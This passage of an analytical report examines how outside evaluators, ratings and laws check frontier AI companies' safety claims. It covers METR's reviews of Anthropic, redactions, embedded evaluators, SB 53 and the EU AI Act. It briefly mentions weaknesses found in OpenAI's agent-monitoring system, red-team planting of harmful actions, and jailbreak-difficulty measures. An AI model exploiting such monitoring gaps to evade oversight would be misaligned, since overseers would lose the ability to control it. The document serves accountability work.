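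The institute could measure how much its standard has changed by asking reviewers to regrade some of the old evidence. If the material that earned Anthropic 2.67 in December now earned 2.4, the standard would have risen by about 0.27, and a stable score would mean the company had improved. The institute could also publish each reviewer's grades, which it keeps confidential, so that outsiders could compare grades from only the six people who served on both panels.

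SaferAI's scores are better suited to showing a trend, because old frameworks remain available and anyone can score them again. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that the ratings already used 65 criteria in July 2025, and Stelling and colleagues intend to keep the method fixed. Their scores aren't comparable with SaferAI's first ratings in 2024, which also covered model cards and research papers. The best test would be to score Anthropic's rewritten policy on the same 65 criteria. A lower score would be good evidence that the company's promises had weakened, though its safeguards might still have improved.

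## Who checks the companies' numbers

The Future of Life Institute takes companies' official reports on trust, but others check some of the companies' claims. How reliable these checks are depends on what the checkers saw, who could stop them from publishing, and what consequences a false statement would have had. The table ranks five kinds of checking from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of check | What it can catch | What it misses |
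|---|---|---|
| The company's word | Contradictions with the company's earlier statements | Whatever the company omits or gets wrong |
| Outside review of a document | Weak arguments and sums that don't add up | False or missing data |
| Audit with access to data | Figures that don't match the company's records | Whatever the auditor doesn't know to ask for |
| Evaluators inside the company | Problems that nobody has written down | Whatever the company keeps from them |
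| Statements that carry legal liability | Nothing directly, but they make lying expensive | Falsehoods that nobody can prove |

Liability is at the bottom of the table because it can give the person who knows the truth a reason to tell it. But it works only alongside some other check:

expected cost of a false statement = chance that someone proves it false × penalty

Suppose the penalty for a false claim is $100 million. If outsiders have a 1% chance of proving the claim false, the company's expected cost is $1 million. If evaluators inside the company raise that chance to 30%, the expected cost rises to $30 million.

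A company can also refuse a voluntary check. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August risk report but had not.

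### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff.

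In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, before fully automating it.

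Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a certain job, up to 17% of the whole staff could still think it can, at 95% confidence (0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05). With 15 answers the limit is 18%, so the miscount barely changed the strength of the evidence. The error matters more as a sign of careless checking, since anyone with the 16 responses could have caught it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because, months after the release, nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key area of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It expected Anthropic to correct the public report in response to its review, and wrote a second version of the review to match.

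Some reviews give the company more control. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let it appear without redactions. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and 212 benchmark scores, all supplied by Anthropic. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

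A company's veto over the publication of reviews matters even if readers never see the company use it. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and vetoes three of those four. The public sees seven reviews, only one of them unfavourable.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR had far better access for its study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and together worked about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to test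 those models itself, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

The table compares the recent pace of progress with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
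| The same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Such speedups may not accelerate overall progress as much, because a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run.

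METR's access was especially useful for checking what Anthropic had told the public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

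The factor of two matters because doubling the pace of progress through automation is enough to cross the research threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate of 1.97 with this much uncertainty doesn't justify a plain "not yet". Someone with only the public version could not have known how close the judgment was.

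The assessment covered only the pace of capability, not that of protection. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capability and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety research therefore still depends on the company's word.

### How to read a redacted report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment discloses this because METR had kept the right to report redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details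 of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so a reader can be fairly confident that those conclusions are its own. But a reader can learn little from the redactions about whether the missing evidence is alarming. Suppose a company that only wanted to protect its secrets would redact such evidence 90% of the time, and a company with bad news to hide would always redact it. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand would then put the odds at only 10 to 9 that the company was hiding bad news.

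The redacted evidence may not be very precise either. METR's overall range, from 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the range from the benchmarks alone, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would let other experts challenge METR's reading, but it probably wouldn't settle how fast Anthropic is progressing.

Readers also have to decide how far to trust METR. Its criticism of the February report shows that it will contradict a company that gives it access. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. One member of the team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work, which reduces the problem. However, people who might later want a job at Anthropic have a similar conflict that is harder to detect.

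Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious argument for anyone who thinks protections need more time, because rivals could use a description of how Anthropic sped up its research to speed up their own. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December (White, 2026). She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee doesn't build AI models, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies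 to this request only if the company expects the committee to leak the report.

Anthropic could also let a second evaluator read the full report in confidence and publish whether it agrees with METR. Or it could promise to release the redacted passages after a year or two, when most of the methods would be out of date. Either step would make METR's judgment easier to check without helping rivals much.

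### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

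Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive internal access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analyses, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive information. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

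Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR would therefore lose something useful if a company ended the relationship.

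In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

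The strongest objection is that METR lacks authority. Bank supervisors can legally demand records and impose changes, whereas METR can only make requests, publish its findings or leave. Staffing is also a limit, since there are six evaluators for about 5,300 employees, or about one for every 880. Social ties are a weaker objection as long as METR keeps publishing unwelcome findings. Amodei now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could address the lack of authority if the law, rather than the company, set the terms of access.

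OpenAI has not gone as far. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible and thinks they have valuable investigations to carry out, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

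An earlier exercise at OpenAI shows why evaluators need continued access, so that they can repeat an attack after the company says it has fixed the weakness. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside the company and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

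Evaluators can also gain independence by covering several companies at once. METR's agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave participating companies no right to approve the industry-wide publication. However, METR says it did not design that pilot to provide robust accountability.

### What the law requires

Four sets of rules bear on what frontier developers must disclose. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

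| Law | Status | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A public safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; serious incidents reported to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models, mostly sent to the EU's AI Office in confidence | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
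| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US securities law | In force | True and complete statements on matters important to investors | Damages to investors, fines and, for deliberate fraud, prison |

SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 reached that amount about every 16 minutes on average.

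The law's coverage is also limited. It requires a report only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model and no one was killed or injured, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

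In the EU, the duties come from the AI Act, and companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. The code is stricter than SB 53 about stolen weights, since signatories must report a serious security breach within five days. The Act's fines are also larger than SB 53's. They can reach 3% of a company's annual revenue, and 3% of Anthropic's revenue from the first half of 2026 alone would be about $490 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. But most of what the companies submit is confidential, so the public has to rely on the regulator to review it properly.

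Securities law carries the heaviest penalties but protects investors, not the public. If a company's prospectus contains a false statement on an important matter, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements elsewhere, such as in a blog post, they usually have to prove intent or recklessness. Anthropic has faced the risk of both kinds of lawsuit since it sold shares to the public in November.

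Suppose an AI company stated in its prospectus that 12% of its research compute went to safety, when the true figure was 6%. Investors could recover money only if the error mattered to someone deciding whether to buy the shares and then caused the shares to lose value. An investor might even prefer the lower figure. Courts often find that no reasonable investor would rely on vague phrases such as Amodei's "substantial fraction".

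None of these laws makes a company publish the share of its staff, money or compute that goes to safety, so outsiders can't use them to test the investment claim. Congress may yet change what states can do, and Amodei says one of the main disputes over a federal AI bill is whether it should stop states from making their own rules. He wants the bill to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he argues that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause, a view Mowshowitz shares.

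### A minimum disclosure

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to the current enthusiasm for verification, arguing that more auditors would not help much if the companies' claims remained too loose to check. She points out that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

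Her second point rules out measuring safety with a single number, but companies could already report several narrower facts in a form that others can check. The facts listed below would be enough for a first test of all three versions of the claim.

| Item | Definition | Period | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Percentage of total compute for each use, in a common unit; doubtful work counts as capability | Quarterly average | Auditor with the job logs and the cloud companies' bills |
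| Staff | Full-time equivalents in safety research, testing, security, policy and moderation, and in total | Quarterly average | Financial auditor, from the payroll |
| Security | Strongest class of attacker the defences would probably stop, and the class they need to stop; models, places and insiders covered | Every six months | Outside team that attempts break-ins |
| Capability thresholds | Best estimate and range for the most capable internal model, under this year's wording and last year's | Quarterly, and within 30 days of wide internal use | Embedded evaluators |
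| Agent incidents | Number at each level of severity, and per billion agent actions, found within 120 days | Monthly, published after the 120 days | Embedded evaluators with the internal incident log |
| Monitoring | Share of agent actions covered, and share of planted harmful actions blocked | Quarterly | Outside team that plants the actions |
| Misuse safeguards | Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak in the new model and in its predecessor | Each major release | AISI or another tester whose results the company can't veto |

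The compute and staff figures would test the investment claim, and the incident figures would test the harm-rate claim. The other four items would test the required-level claim in different ways. A senior executive should sign the whole disclosure, and listed companies should include it in their quarterly reports to investors. Checkers should be free to publish any disagreement with the company's figures, even if they have to leave out the supporting details.

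Companies will object that rivals could learn from their compute figures. They could avoid most of this problem by publishing total compute as an index, with the first quarter set at 100. Rivals would then learn how fast a company's compute was growing but not how many chips it had. The index is enough to calculate the growth ratio, which needs only relative changes. If the index rises from 100 to 140 while safety's share falls from 6% to 5%, safety compute rises from 6 to 7, and the growth ratio is ln(7/6) ÷ ln 1.4, or about 0.46.

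For security, a company can name the class of attacker it defends against without describing its defences. If it is still repairing a serious weakness, it could reasonably delay reporting that one item by a few months, provided the checker confirms the reason.

Companies could show a trend in compute and staff without waiting a year. They already keep payrolls, and any company with usable records of its computing jobs could apply the same definitions to the first quarter of 2026. An auditor could then check the figures for two dates at once, and outsiders would have a first growth ratio as soon as the company published them.
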